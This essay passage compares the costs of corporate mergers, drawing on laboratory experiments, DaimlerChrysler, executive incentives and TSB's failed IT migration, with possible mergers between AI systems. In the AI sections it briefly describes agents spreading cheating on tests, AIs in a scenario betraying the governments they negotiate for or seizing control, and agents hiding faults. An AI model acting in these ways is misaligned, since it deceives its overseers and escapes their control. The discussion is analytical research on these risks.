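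People with different conventions may want exactly the same outcome and still fail to produce it. When their values differ, they disagree about which outcome to pursue. Besley and Persson, in *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design and Performance*, treat culture as values that people have internalised. They follow the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, whose definition of culture included assumptions about how the world ought to be.

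When two AIs merge, the compromise utility function specifies the merged agent's goals but not its working conventions. If mismatched conventions alone can damage a merger, the damage could occur even when the two AIs agree perfectly on goals.

### A merger in the laboratory

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, created small firms with different conventions and then merged them. Each firm began as a pair of students, from Caltech or Carnegie Mellon, who had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, the experimenter showed one student, the manager, eight of the pictures in a particular order. The manager described them, and the other student, the employee, had to pick out the same eight in the same order. The two swapped roles after each round. Each earned a dollar per round minus a cent for every three seconds it took, so a 60-second round paid them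 80 cents each.

At first the descriptions were long. One pair described the three people in a picture, their clothes, one woman's hair and the charts on their computer screens. After several rounds they said only "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". One pair named a picture "Uday Rao" because somebody in it looked like a professor of that name who was teaching them both.

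After 20 rounds, Weber and Camerer merged two firms, choosing at random which would take over the other. For ten more rounds, one member of the acquiring firm served as manager and described the pictures to two employees at once, their old partner and one student from the acquired firm. The fourth student had no further part in the task. Each employee could finish separately, and the manager earned the average of their earnings.

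The average times over 11 sessions were:

| Stage | Seconds per round |
|---|---|
| First round | 249 |
| Tenth round | 95 |
| Twentieth round | 48 |
| Last five rounds before the merger | 52 |
| First round after the merger | 130 |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 |
| Last five rounds after the merger | 61 |

In all 11 sessions, the first five rounds after the merger were slower than the last five before it. The merger slowed the old partners as well as the newcomers. In the first merged round, the newcomers took 146 seconds on average and the old partners took 114. In the session with the Uday Rao picture, the newcomer had never heard of him, so the old partner, who knew the answer, lost time while the manager found another description. By the fourth round, newcomers and old partners both took about 80 seconds.

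Weber and Camerer tested whether the merged groups slowed down because they were larger, since describing pictures to two people may be harder than describing them to one. They ran five control sessions in which groups of three worked together from the start, and these groups were no slower than the pairs.

The experiment didn't include a newcomer who had never seen the pictures, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from having a rival set of names and how much from not knowing the manager's. Weber and Camerer suggest that a newcomer might even learn faster, with no old names to get in the way. But the merged firms started faster than complete beginners, at 130 seconds instead of 249, so some of what people had learned carried over.

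The players' pay gave them almost no conflict of interest. Everyone earned more by finishing sooner, with no reward for defending their own firm's names. The only small conflict was between employees, whose pay depended on their individual times, so a 30-second explanation for one could cost the other about ten cents. The loss therefore came from mismatched conventions, which fits Hanson's doubt that matched values are enough for good coordination.

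The merged firms also recovered about 85 per cent of the loss, going from 59 seconds slower than the separate firms in their first five rounds to 9 seconds slower in their last five. They also needed three people where the separate firms had needed four. If everyone received the same fixed wage, the merged firm would be cheaper to run whenever a round took less than about 69 seconds, which it did from the sixth round on. At 61 seconds per round, it would have needed about 25 rounds of savings to make up for its first five, so whether this merger failed depends on how long the firm lasts.

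### Misjudging the problem

Before each merger, the students saw both firms' past times and predicted the average for the next ten rounds. Weber and Camerer offered the student who would be left out of the merged firm $10 for a prediction within three seconds of the actual average and $4 for one within 20 seconds. The firms had recently been taking 52 seconds. The average prediction was 69 seconds and the actual average was 86, so the students foresaw only about half of the slowdown. Of 43 predictions, 33 were too optimistic.

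Afterwards the students tended to blame each other. On a nine-point scale of competence, the acquired employees rated their original partner 6.7 and their new manager 4.8. Employees who had stayed with their old manager rated the manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2, even though they recognised the newcomer had the harder job. Managers also rated newcomers lower than their old partners (5.5 compared with 6.4), but that difference could easily be chance.

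Some sessions became tense. One manager kept telling a new employee to look for the coffee mugs in a picture that the employee's old firm had named after a cupboard in the background. The employee found the right picture and asked whether it had a cupboard, but the annoyed manager wouldn't check, which delayed them further.

Weber and Camerer hypothesized that people who make this mistake in a real company may fire colleagues or resign just before the work gets easier. If they are right, a misunderstanding that would have passed could permanently damage the company. They left the idea for later experiments to test, since their own players could neither fire anyone nor leave.

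### DaimlerChrysler

Weber and Camerer's main real-world example is DaimlerChrysler. In 1998 Daimler-Benz, the German maker of Mercedes cars, and the American carmaker Chrysler combined through a share swap worth about $37 billion and presented it as a merger of equals. Two years later, according to the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, Daimler installed a German management team. The combined company's market value fell from nearly $100 billion at the start to $44 billion. In 2007 the private equity firm Cerberus agreed to invest €5.5 billion in Chrysler for an 80.1 per cent stake, according to DW's *Daimler to Sell Chrysler* (2007).

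Weber and Camerer attribute the merger's failure largely to cultural differences. Daimler had a formal, structured management style, while Chrysler's was relaxed and freewheeling, and the two companies had different views about pay and travel expenses. Many of Chrysler's important executives and engineers left.

But the conflict was partly about power. Chrysler's employees resented what they saw as Daimler's attempt to take over the whole organisation. *The DaimlerChrysler Mitsubishi merger* (Begley and Donnelly, 2011) argues that the Germans were dominant from the beginning. Chrysler's shareholders received about 42 per cent of the combined company, its headquarters were in Germany, and Chrysler's chairman soon lost influence.

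In a 2000 interview, the *Financial Times* quoted Daimler's chief executive, Jürgen Schrempp, as saying that the companies had called the deal a merger of equals "for psychological reasons". The investor Kirk Kerkorian sued, alleging a disguised takeover. Schrempp testified that the newspaper had misrepresented him but that he had not asked for a correction (Herald-Standard, *Schrempp completes testimony in Daimler case*). DaimlerChrysler won the case in 2005 (DW, *DaimlerChrysler Wins Kerkorian Court Case*, 2005). Regardless of the ruling, employees who expected to be equal partners and found themselves in a subsidiary had a grievance that a shared vocabulary wouldn't have fixed.

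Other explanations have little to do with culture. Dieter Zetsche, who ran Chrysler for five years and later, as Daimler's chief executive, sold it, told a Wharton audience that the companies had overestimated how much Mercedes technology they could pass on to Chrysler. The car market had also worsened, and Chrysler's pension and health obligations had reached $50 billion. Asked about leading across cultures, Zetsche called the differences between American and German management styles minor. He was defending his own record, but the obligations were a serious problem on their own.

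Riach and Schneider (2022), in *The DaimlerChrysler takeover failure revisited from a varieties-of-capitalism perspective*, also reject culture clash as the main explanation. One of them worked for Daimler-Benz and DaimlerChrysler for 14 years. They blame top managers for failing to combine the companies' complementary strengths and for trying to spread a production system developed in Germany without allowing for how much it depended on German institutions.

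Chrysler might have struggled even without the merger. The Chicago Fed's *The mouse that roared* (2007) put the sale in the context of a crisis in the American car industry. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler were all losing market share and facing rising health care costs, and several parts makers were bankrupt.

People can easily use culture to explain a merger's result once they know it, as a later merger in the same industry shows. *Cars and culture* (2015), from the Spanish business school IESE, attributes the DaimlerChrysler breakup to cultural differences. It then describes the Chinese carmaker Geely's 2010 purchase of Sweden's Volvo, which observers regarded as a success. *Cars and culture* treats the vast cultural differences in that deal as valuable opportunities to learn.

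### Evidence from many mergers

Researchers can avoid picking a memorable example by studying many mergers at once. Some have asked employees to recall how similar their companies were before merging, and others have scored similarity from published case studies. Both methods have linked similarity to better results, but Weber and Camerer explain why neither proves that culture was the cause. In the surveys, people who took part in a successful merger may remember more similarity than there was, and employees who left don't return the questionnaires. In the case studies, writers are drawn to spectacular successes and failures, and the person scoring a case usually knows how the merger turned out.

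National culture is easier to measure independently of how a merger went, because researchers can survey the general public. *Lost in Translation?* (Ahern, Daminelli and Fracassi, 2010) used such surveys to compare mergers across 52 countries between 1991 and 2008. It measured how far countries differed in trust, deference to authority, and individualism. Pairs of countries at the 75th percentile of cultural distance had about half as many mergers as pairs at the 25th percentile.

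The mergers that did take place across large cultural distances also produced smaller gains. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of distance in trust or individualism lowered the two companies' combined return at the announcement by 25 to 30 per cent of the median return, or more than $50 million for companies of average size. This evidence bears on the sceptic's argument more directly than most because it measures the joint gain, not just the acquirer's share.

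Ahern and colleagues controlled for differences in law, religion, language and trade arrangements. Because economic ties might have shaped the cultures, they also used genetic and physical differences between populations as a stand-in for cultural distance, and got the same results. This check is limited because such differences may reflect centuries of separate history as well as culture. Another limitation is that announcement returns measure what investors expect, and investors may expect culture clashes because they have read about DaimlerChrysler. Ahern and colleagues also looked at long-run returns and found nothing that changed their conclusions.

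Culture also affected how the companies divided the gain. Acquirers from more trusting countries did better relative to their targets. A move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the difference in trust was worth about $41 million to a median-sized acquirer with a median-sized target.

These results concern national values, which Ahern and colleagues deliberately separate from corporate practices. They cite a 1996 survey of chief executives in which national differences predicted stress and lack of cooperation better than corporate differences did. On this view, practices are easier to change than values. The laboratory firms regained most of their lost speed within ten rounds, which is consistent with that view.

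*Do Cultural Differences Matter in Mergers and Acquisitions?* (Stahl and Voigt, 2008) combined 46 studies covering 10,710 deals. It found that cultural differences affected how well people integrated, how far the companies achieved their planned synergies, and what shareholders earned, but the effects differed and sometimes ran in opposite directions. They also depended on whether the companies were in related businesses, which cultural differences a study measured, and how researchers designed it.

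*Meta-analyses of culture's consequences for acquisition performance* (Rottig, 2017) examined organisational and national culture separately in 24 samples covering 5,496 acquisitions. Differences in organisational culture were consistently associated with worse performance, while national differences had a dual effect. This supports the sceptic more than Stahl and Voigt's result does, but a meta-analysis has the weaknesses of the studies it combines, including any hindsight bias.

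Newer studies measure culture from text, which reduces the dependence on memory. Li, Mai and colleagues (2021) analysed 209,480 transcripts of calls in which executives discuss results with investors. They used machine learning to find words associated with innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork, then scored companies on each value for every year from 2001 to 2018. A related study, *Corporate Culture and Mergers and Acquisitions*, found that companies with similar scores, particularly for innovation, quality or teamwork, are more likely to merge. If companies tend to avoid badly matched partners, completed mergers will understate the damage that random pairings would do.

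*Corporate culture and M&A deals* used employees' online reviews of their employers, which should be closer to daily working life than what executives tell investors. Among American mergers, announcement returns were higher when the two companies' cultures were very similar or very different than when they were in between. This could explain why studies disagree about whether cultural difference harms mergers or benefits them. But the reviews can't show whether two teams use different words for the same thing, so the cause that Weber and Camerer isolated remains hard to observe in real companies.

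### What a firm gains and loses when people agree

The results may be mixed partly because a shared culture also has drawbacks. Van den Steen (2010), in *Culture Clash*, modeled culture as shared beliefs and values. In the model, people who agree delegate more, monitor each other less, put in more effort, coordinate faster, communicate more, and spend less time trying to influence one another's decisions. But they also experiment less and gather less information.

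A manager who thinks customers care most about price will happily let a subordinate who agrees choose the next product, but will want to supervise the choice if the subordinate thinks customers care most about quality. However, two people who both feel sure about price have little reason to pay for a survey, even though they may both be wrong.

When two firms each have strong internal agreement but hold different beliefs from each other, the merged firm has less agreement than either had alone. The model then implies more supervision, weaker motivation and slower coordination, but also more experiments and more information. Overall, the merger may hurt a company that makes a well-understood product and help one in a changing market.

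The problem in Weber and Camerer's experiment was different. Their students agreed about the task but lacked a common vocabulary, so a glossary would help them. It would not help Van den Steen's employees, who could understand each other perfectly and still disagree about what will work.

### Would merging AIs face a culture clash?

AI systems can develop conventions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had agents built on language models play a naming game. In each round, two agents independently picked a name from a list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and didn't know it belonged to a larger population, yet whole populations settled on a single name. Sometimes a population strongly favoured one name even though its agents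 had shown no preference individually.

Two populations of AI agents could therefore have different codes when they merge, as Arrow's firms do. The danger is greatest where the original AIs keep working side by side, as Deep-1 and Agent-4 do in the AI Futures Project's scenario. It also applies to Ngo's coalitions, whose members must understand one another's proposals before they can vote on them or bargain over them.

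Dai's third AI is in a different position. It is a single successor, so it has no fellow members with whom to negotiate a vocabulary. It would have to interpret the information that its two makers hand over, which may use different codes, but it could do that by translating the records once. (If developers instead tried to join two existing neural networks, mismatched concepts inside the models would be a matter of integration costs.)

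A powerful successor would probably run as many copies. These would start with the same conventions, like recruits who took the same training course, but groups working on different tasks might later develop their own. This could become a real disadvantage of being large, but not of merging, since an equally large AI that had never merged would face it too.

The disagreements in Van den Steen's model could also disappear if two AI systems merged into a single successor with one set of beliefs. Neither half would then need to supervise the other. But the successor might experiment less, because no part of it would be confident enough in a rival theory to test it. Its designers could partly avoid this by having it value information properly, or by keeping the two original sets of beliefs separate, as Critch's machine does.

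AIs that have to learn each other's conventions may do so much faster than people. Over the ten merged rounds, the students' slowdown added up to about 340 seconds per employee. Some students had asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged firm started work. AIs could exchange complete glossaries or transcripts of every previous round, so the newcomer would know who Uday Rao was before seeing the first picture.

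Real organisations have far more than 16 names to learn, and nobody has written down all of their conventions. An AI might likewise have habits that it can't list because it has never had to explain them. But unlike companies, which can't copy their workforces to rehearse a merger, two AIs could run copies of themselves together on trial tasks before committing to one. They could find many of the mismatches between their habits this way, and measure the slowdown that the students had to guess.

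Agents that learn quickly from each other might pick up bad habits as easily as useful ones. Suppose one group of agents works honestly, while the other is used to cheating to pass its tests. If agents copy whatever they see their teammates get away with, the two groups could quickly settle their differences and both end up cheating.

Whether a group cheats matters in a way that its name for a picture doesn't. If two groups with different conduct merged, they would need some way to choose which conduct to keep, even if everyone learned the new vocabulary in the first minute.

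## Divergent incentives inside a merged company

A corporate merger gives two businesses the same owners, but it doesn't change what the people inside them want. An engineer who liked working for a small company won't start to like large ones just because the shareholders sold. Merging the values of two AI systems would combine the goals themselves. Divergent incentives could therefore explain many failed corporate mergers without being much evidence about AI, provided that no part of the merged AI keeps its own goals.

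### Chief executives who gain when shareholders lose

A chief executive who buys another company spends the shareholders' money, and may gain from the purchase even if the shareholders lose. Larger companies usually pay their chief executives more, and running one also brings power and status. Economists call growth pursued for these reasons empire-building. *CEO Incentives and Acquisitions* (Dasgupta, Shu and Zhu, 2025) cites a finding that a third of top American executives have bonuses explicitly tied to firm size, and that these bonuses lead to more acquisitions.

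Harford and Li (2007), in *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance*, compared acquiring chief executives' wealth a year before and a year after 370 mergers between listed American companies from 1993 to 2000. They counted salary, new grants of shares and options, and existing holdings. Among acquirers whose shares underperformed, the shares lagged the market by roughly 52 per cent, according to the University of Washington's *CEOs reap financial benefits from mergers regardless of stock performance* (2007). Three-quarters of the chief executives in that group still became richer, because the new grants more than made up for the losses on their old shares. Companies with stronger boards were better at making their chief executives share the losses.

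This pattern may be limited to the 1990s. In *Acquisitions and CEO Compensation Changes*, Bargeron and Denis (2021) found that from 1993 to 2005 chief executives' pay rose by about 8 percentage points more in years when their company announced a sizeable acquisition. From 2006 to 2018 there was no difference. The extra pay had come with deals in which the acquirer paid entirely in its own shares, and those fell from 23 to 6 per cent of acquisitions.

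Bargeron and Denis also offer a more innocent explanation for the extra pay. A target's owners who accept shares worry that the shares are overpriced. The acquirer's chief executive can partly reassure them by taking more pay in the same shares, but then needs a larger package to make up for the added risk. The pay rises were no larger at companies with weak governance, which is evidence against empire-building. But Bargeron and Denis measured only pay, so they couldn't detect a chief executive who simply enjoys running a bigger company.

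A change in American disclosure rules provides a better test of whether pay affects which deals companies make. Since 2018, listed companies have had to publish the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's. Dasgupta and colleagues found that after this change, the link between the chief executive's pay and the size of the company weakened by 60 per cent at companies with high ratios. These companies made fewer large acquisitions, and investors reacted better to the ones they made. They also made more small acquisitions, to which investors reacted worse.

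Dasgupta and colleagues explain both changes by how chief executives spend their time. When a larger company reliably brings a raise, chief executives have little reason to examine a large target closely, since even a bad one brings the raise. Once the raise shrinks, checking large targets becomes worthwhile, and small ones get less attention. The average reaction to all deals didn't change, so shareholders saw no obvious overall benefit. The companies with high ratios may also have changed in other ways around 2018. Still, the opposite movements of large and small deals would be hard to explain if chief executives had only ever considered the shareholders.

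### Honest overconfidence

A chief executive who wants exactly what the shareholders want can still make bad acquisitions by overestimating what the combined company will achieve. The economist Richard Roll proposed this "hubris hypothesis" in 1986. It predicts many of the same bad deals as empire-building, so researchers need a way to tell an overconfident chief executive from a selfish one.

Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, looked at when chief executives exercised their own share options. A chief executive's job and much of their wealth already depend on one company, so a cautious one would exercise options that are well in the money and invest the proceeds elsewhere. Some held their options until just before expiry, and typically ended up worse off than if they had diversified. An empire-builder who knew that the company was making poor acquisitions would have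 no reason to bet on its shares like this.

In a sample of 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, the odds of making an acquisition were 65 per cent higher under overconfident chief executives. The acquirer's shares lost an average of 0.90 per cent over the three days around the announcement, compared with 0.12 per cent under other chief executives. The difference in the number of deals was largest at companies with plenty of cash, because overconfident chief executives think outside investors undervalue their company and so dislike raising money from them.

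Malmendier and Tate got similar results when they measured overconfidence by counting press articles that called a chief executive "confident" or "optimistic" rather than "cautious" or "frugal". The chief executives who kept their options lost money on them, and investors had a poor opinion of their deals. Both facts are hard to reconcile with another explanation Malmendier and Tate considered, that these executives knew something good about the company.

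Hubris matters for the comparison with AI because better-matched goals wouldn't prevent it. Two AIs could share all their goals and still overestimate what they would achieve by merging.

### Lobbying headquarters

After a merger, executives at headquarters divide one budget between the two businesses. The managers of each business then have a reason to spend time lobbying those executives. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called the resulting losses influence costs. These costs include the time spent lobbying and the bad decisions executives make when they believe a slanted report.

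A merged company might have to choose which of two divisions gets a new plant. The plant would be equally useful in either, but each manager values having it in their own division at 10. Lobbying takes staff time that costs the division 3, and its manager counts that cost in full. If only one manager lobbies, that manager gets the plant. If both or neither lobby, each has an even chance of getting it.

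If neither manager lobbies, each has an even chance of getting the plant and can expect 5. If only one lobbies, that manager gets 10 − 3 = 7 and the other gets nothing. If both lobby, each can expect 5 − 3 = 2. Each manager therefore does better by lobbying, whatever the other does. When both lobby, their chances are still even, and the effort costs the company 6 without giving it any new information.

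As separate companies, neither division could have obtained the other's money with a better presentation. They lobby because headquarters now has the power to move money between them. Headquarters can end the lobbying by giving up some of that power, for example with a rule that the divisions take turns, but then it can't respond when one division really does need the plant more. Influence costs also help explain why it is so hard to maintain selective intervention, the policy of leaving an acquired business alone unless interference would help.

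### Paying divisions to cooperate

Even a fully informed headquarters, which lobbying could not mislead, may put money in the wrong place to keep the peace. *The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) models a company with two divisions whose managers choose their own investments. Each manager can invest in something that helps the whole company if the other does the same, or in something that mainly helps their own division.

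*The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (NBER, 1998) uses Gucci's handbags and perfumes to illustrate how a manager's incentives can diverge from the company's. Both businesses gain if each protects the brand's reputation for quality. But a manager could raise one division's profits by letting quality slip, and perhaps get a better job elsewhere on the strength of those profits.

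In the model, managers are more tempted to look after themselves when their divisions differ greatly in resources or opportunities. Headquarters can restore cooperation by moving money from the division with better investments to the one with worse investments. If it moves $50 million from a division that earns 20 per cent a year to one that earns 5 per cent, the company gives up $7.5 million a year. The transfer is worthwhile if cooperation is worth $10 million. If the managers had no interests of their own, the company would gain the $10 million without giving up the $7.5 million.

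Data on American companies from 1980 to 1993 fitted the model. Companies whose divisions had more varied opportunities were worth less and tended to move funds toward the divisions with worse opportunities. On average, investors valued diversified companies 9.6 per cent below comparable single-business ones, though some traded at a premium.

Economists disagree about how much of this discount diversification causes. Malmendier and Tate note that some attribute it to flaws in the data or to diversified companies buying businesses that were already cheap. They also cite Antoinette Schoar's 2002 study of individual plants, which confirmed that diversifying by acquisition does harm.

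### Two workforces, two pay scales

Merged companies often have employees who do the same work for different pay. If one company brings 100 engineers on $80,000 and the other brings 100 on $100,000, raising the lower salaries to match the higher ones costs $2 million a year. Keeping the difference saves that money, but the lower-paid engineers now work beside colleagues who earn $20,000 more.

In *Redesigning Teams and Incentives*, Montmarquette, Rullière and colleagues (2002) studied what happens when managers used to different pay schemes have to work together. Their subjects were 36 managers at a large drug company recently formed from a French and a German one. One of the old companies had paid its managers a fixed wage, while the other had added rewards for reaching targets.

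In each one-minute round, the managers uncovered a hidden curve on a screen from left to right, trying to reach its higher parts. Only fast steps lost them points, but slow steps wouldn't get them to the top in time. The managers worked in teams of three. Each earned a fixed wage for reaching a modest height, and all three got a bonus if their combined height was large enough. A manager could therefore take fewer fast steps and hope that the other two would earn the bonus for the team.

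For ten rounds, all the members of a team came from the same pre-merger company and worked under a pay scheme modelled on that company's. For the next ten, everyone worked under a common scheme with an individual target reward, and the most a manager could earn in a round rose from 100 points to 120. In these later rounds, teams could include managers from both pre-merger companies in two of the three sessions, but not in the third.

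The common scheme raised effort by almost 12 points on the curve's 100-point scale. But mixing the teams affected the two groups differently. Managers from the fixed-wage company spent about 8 points less on fast steps than their former colleagues whose teams stayed separate. Managers from the other company didn't cut back. (The fixed-wage managers also reached slightly lower heights in mixed teams, though that difference could easily be chance.)

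The experiment can't show whether the fixed-wage managers were reacting to their new teammates or to news about pay. In the mixed sessions, everyone learned how the other group had been paid in the first ten rounds, while in the separate session nobody knew there was another group. The separate session is also an imprecise benchmark because it had only 12 managers.

In a later version of the study, Montmarquette, Rullière and colleagues (2004) suggested that the two companies' old pay schemes had attracted different kinds of people. If so, a merged company can put everyone on the same scheme and still have two groups that respond to it differently.

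### People who leave

An acquirer owns the target's patents and machines, but the staff can leave. New employees often leave even when no acquisition is involved, so counting departures after acquisitions doesn't show that the acquisitions caused them. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) therefore compares employees who arrived through an acquisition with the same acquirer's regular hires from the same year.

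Kim used American census records on 3,700 acquisitions of young high-tech companies between 1990 and 2011, covering about 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million ordinary hires. Kim matched the two groups by earnings, age and gender, and excluded founders and the earliest employees, who might have had a say in the sale. In the first year after the acquisition, 34 per cent of the acquired workers left, compared with 12 per cent of similar hires. The gap narrowed in later years, which Kim attributes to people finding out quickly whether they fit.

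Kim's explanation is that acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, didn't choose their employer. To test this, Kim measured how entrepreneurial each company was by how often its former employees had moved on to start-ups. Acquired workers were more likely to leave if their old company was more entrepreneurial than the one that bought it. The same mismatch made almost no difference to ordinary hires, who presumably knew what the company was like when they joined.

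The employees an acquirer most wants to keep seem to be the hardest to retain. Acquired workers in the top quarter of earners were especially likely to leave, though only from the second year, perhaps because they were waiting to receive shares they had been promised. Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, used more than 30 million résumés to make a similar comparison for companies backed by venture capital, and also found much higher turnover among acquired employees, most of all in critical executive, technical and sales roles.

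Census records don't distinguish people who resign from people who lose their jobs. Kim reduced this problem by counting only workers who stayed for at least two quarters. Acquired workers who left were not much more likely to become unemployed than ordinary hires who left. Departures were also no higher when the target owned patents, though they should have been if acquirers were keeping the technology and dismissing the staff. Some departures may still have been dismissals, but these checks make it unlikely that mass layoffs explain the gap.

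Among companies that bought several start-ups, each earlier purchase was associated with a departure rate 0.9 percentage points lower after a mismatched acquisition. Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found a smaller gap in departures when the founders stayed or when the acquirer kept the target as a separate unit. But keeping the target separate gives up some of the benefits of combining the two companies.

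### Dai's argument that AIs avoid these costs

Apart from hubris, all the problems above depend on people in the company wanting different things. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai expected AI-run companies to grow so large because copies of one obedient AI would all want the same things.

Some of the costs that Dai expected such companies to avoid seem to come from simple ignorance. For example, suppose one company makes a component for 4 and sells it for 7. A machine maker would have to spend another 4 to turn the component into a machine that sells for 10, so the machine maker can pay at most 6 for it. A sale at 5 would benefit both companies. But the seller can't offer a discount only to customers who need one, because every customer would claim to need it. The sale doesn't happen, and the two companies miss a joint gain of 2.

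Common ownership alone may not recover it. If the owner judges each division by its own profits, the component division still wants 7 and the machine division still has a reason to understate what it can pay. Copies of an AI with a shared goal could ask each other for the true figures. Dai made this point in the comments on the post, where a commenter also quoted an earlier version from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom noted that the parts of an AI need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole, and that such an AI would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

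Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling for AIs of about human ability, if developers can get them to do what a particular person intends. But he doubted that differences in values are the main reason large organisations struggle. In his experience of large companies, he had wanted nothing different from his employer but couldn't understand the company's plan because it was too big and complicated. Explaining a large plan to one another might also take loyal AIs a lot of effort, and different parts of the company would still be good at different things.

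Dai replied that a company of loyal AIs could avoid explaining the whole plan by running each division like a separate company, while a chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions. Shah answered that a division inside a giant company might have no competitors, which would make it harder to tell whether it is doing badly and leave nobody to replace it with. Dai thought separate accounts would help. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly worries that the internal plans of companies made up of AI copies may drift away from reality without profits and losses in a real market to correct them.

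By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest hurt companies more than these other problems do. Dai remained somewhat uncertain because Hanson doubted that matched values are enough. Hanson hadn't said what else gets in the way, but one possibility is mismatched conventions like those in Weber and Camerer's experiment.

### What "shared goals" has to mean

Dai's argument works only if no part of the merged agent has its own goals. Running the same software everywhere doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two identical AIs each want their own division to be as large as possible. Their goals can be described in the same words, but they will lobby against each other for the new plant, as the human managers did. To avoid this conflict, the copies have to care about the same outcome, such as the company's total profit or the wishes of one person.

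AIs that share a goal also have to keep that goal as they learn different jobs. Dai compared AIs with software copies of human brains, which Carl Shulman had discussed in a paper on "superorganisms". A company could staff every post with copies of one loyal person, who would be mediocre at many of the jobs. Or it could copy the best person for each job and end up with a workforce that wants many different things. Dai thought that copies of an AI could probably specialise without losing their common goals. This depends on whether developers can train an AI for a new job without changing its goals.

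### A single successor with one utility function

The third AI in Dai's original proposal meets the condition if its makers build it correctly, because every copy it runs tries to maximise the same compromise utility function. In the example of the new plant, neither copy managing a division would gain from having the plant for itself. Both would report honestly, so the company would keep the 6 that the human managers spent on lobbying. Headquarters wouldn't have to bribe a weak division to cooperate, and no part of the AI would resent another's share of the budget or resign.

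Overconfidence would remain, and could be worse. In a human company, a sceptical finance director can argue against an acquisition, but if an AI overestimates its abilities, all its copies are likely to make the same mistake.

Agency costs could also reappear between the AI and the people it is supposed to serve. Patel expects this problem to intensify in automated companies, because the AIs running them would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know almost nothing. The same problem can arise when AIs negotiate a merger on others' behalf. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AIs that design Consensus-1 betray both governments. A merger between AIs can therefore solve the agency problem inside the new agent and still be a disaster for the people it is supposed to serve.

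### An organisation of separately trained agents

Agency costs return if the merged organisation still runs many agents trained for different tasks. In the discussion with Dai, Shah raised Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a particular job. Shah expected conflicts of interest between such services, and Dai agreed.

For example, a purchasing agent trained to cut the price of parts might buy cheap ones that soon break. A repair agent trained to finish jobs quickly might patch them up instead of reporting that they keep breaking. Neither has a reason to keep the total cost down, so something has to monitor them. If they compete for computing time, each also has a reason to exaggerate how much it needs, which creates influence costs again.

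A merger adds to the problem by combining agents whose developers rewarded different things, much as the drug company combined managers from two pay schemes. The alliance between Deep-1 and Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's scenario is an extreme case, since each side would take over if it could. Ngo's coalitions, whose members keep separate decision rights, would also face these problems, so he wants procedures that reward honest reporting.

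The costs might still be lower than in a human company. An owner can retrain an AI agent, replace it with a copy of a better one, or test how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, none of which is possible with a division manager. But each of these remedies is a form of monitoring, which Dai's third AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

Dai expected competition to favour a single AI over a collection of services because of the conflicts between the services. Shah thought the collection might still win because it seems easier to build. If he is right, the first large mergers of AI systems may have one owner, two sets of agents and no common goal, which would make them more like company mergers than Dai's proposal is.

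## Integration costs in companies and in AI models

Two companies with the same goals and working habits can still lose money on a merger, because joining their operations is expensive. They have to move customers onto one computer system, choose between overlapping products, and agree on one procedure for each task, from approving loans to paying suppliers. Merging two AI systems would also take work, though they would be joining very different things.

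### What companies expect and what they get

The consultancy McKinsey drew on its own integration work to build a database of 160 mergers, and compared the gains that companies had planned with what they achieved. According to McKinsey Quarterly's *Where mergers go wrong*, managers delivered almost all the planned cost savings in about 60 per cent of mergers. In about a quarter, they had overestimated the savings by at least 25 per cent. But almost 70 per cent of the mergers fell short of their plans for extra revenue, for instance from selling one company's products to the other's customers. McKinsey sells advice on integration, and the mergers it knows well may not be typical.

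Acquirers that overestimate the savings are likely to overpay. In one of McKinsey's cases, the target was worth $2.5 billion including the planned savings, but would have been worth only $2.3 billion if the estimate of those savings had been 25 per cent too high.

Companies also underestimate the cost of integration. A chemical manufacturer promised to cut its annual expenses by $210 million at a one-off cost of $250 million, which the savings would have covered in little more than a year. Earlier deals suggested a cost of at least $450 million, which would take more than two years to recover. The company went over budget, saved less than it had promised and missed its growth targets.

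Customers often leave during the disruption, and McKinsey estimates that the average merging company loses 2 to 5 per cent of them. One large American bank closed more than three-quarters of the branches it had acquired, then found that the target's customers relied heavily on branches. So many left that the deal became unprofitable.

Savings also require persistent attention from managers, which leaves them less time for customers. McKinsey found signs that savings not achieved within about the first full budget year may never arrive. Other savings don't last. A medical-products company planned to save money by closing plants, but it was growing so fast that it would soon have needed them again.

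### How TSB's migration failed

The failed computer migration at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, is unusually well documented because regulators investigated it. This account follows the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022).

After Lloyds Banking Group spun off TSB in 2014, it continued to run TSB's computer systems under contract. In March 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB. Sabadell had bought other banks in Spain and moved them onto its system, Proteo. It aimed to do the same with TSB by the end of 2017, which required a new version of Proteo for the British market. A Sabadell subsidiary would build and run it.

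TSB set the main move for 5 November 2017 and planned backwards from that date. It later acknowledged that it had chosen the date with very little information. In September 2017 it postponed the move and announced a new target of early 2018, almost a month before its board approved a new plan. The project soon fell behind that plan too, and TSB deviated from its testing schedule to keep to the new target.

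The new system ran in two data centres at once, so that key services would survive if one centre failed. TSB had planned to test both centres together under heavy use, but in the weeks before the move it accepted the subsidiary's proposal to test only one. IT staff made this decision informally, without recording it or referring it to senior managers, because they didn't think it created a risk. The final test report arrived on 17 April 2018, the day before the board met to approve the last steps.

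TSB moved its customers' data successfully over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed almost immediately, and the problems affected all 550 branches. One cause was configuration errors in the two data centres, which the missing test might have revealed. Returning to the Lloyds system was largely impossible once the data had moved.

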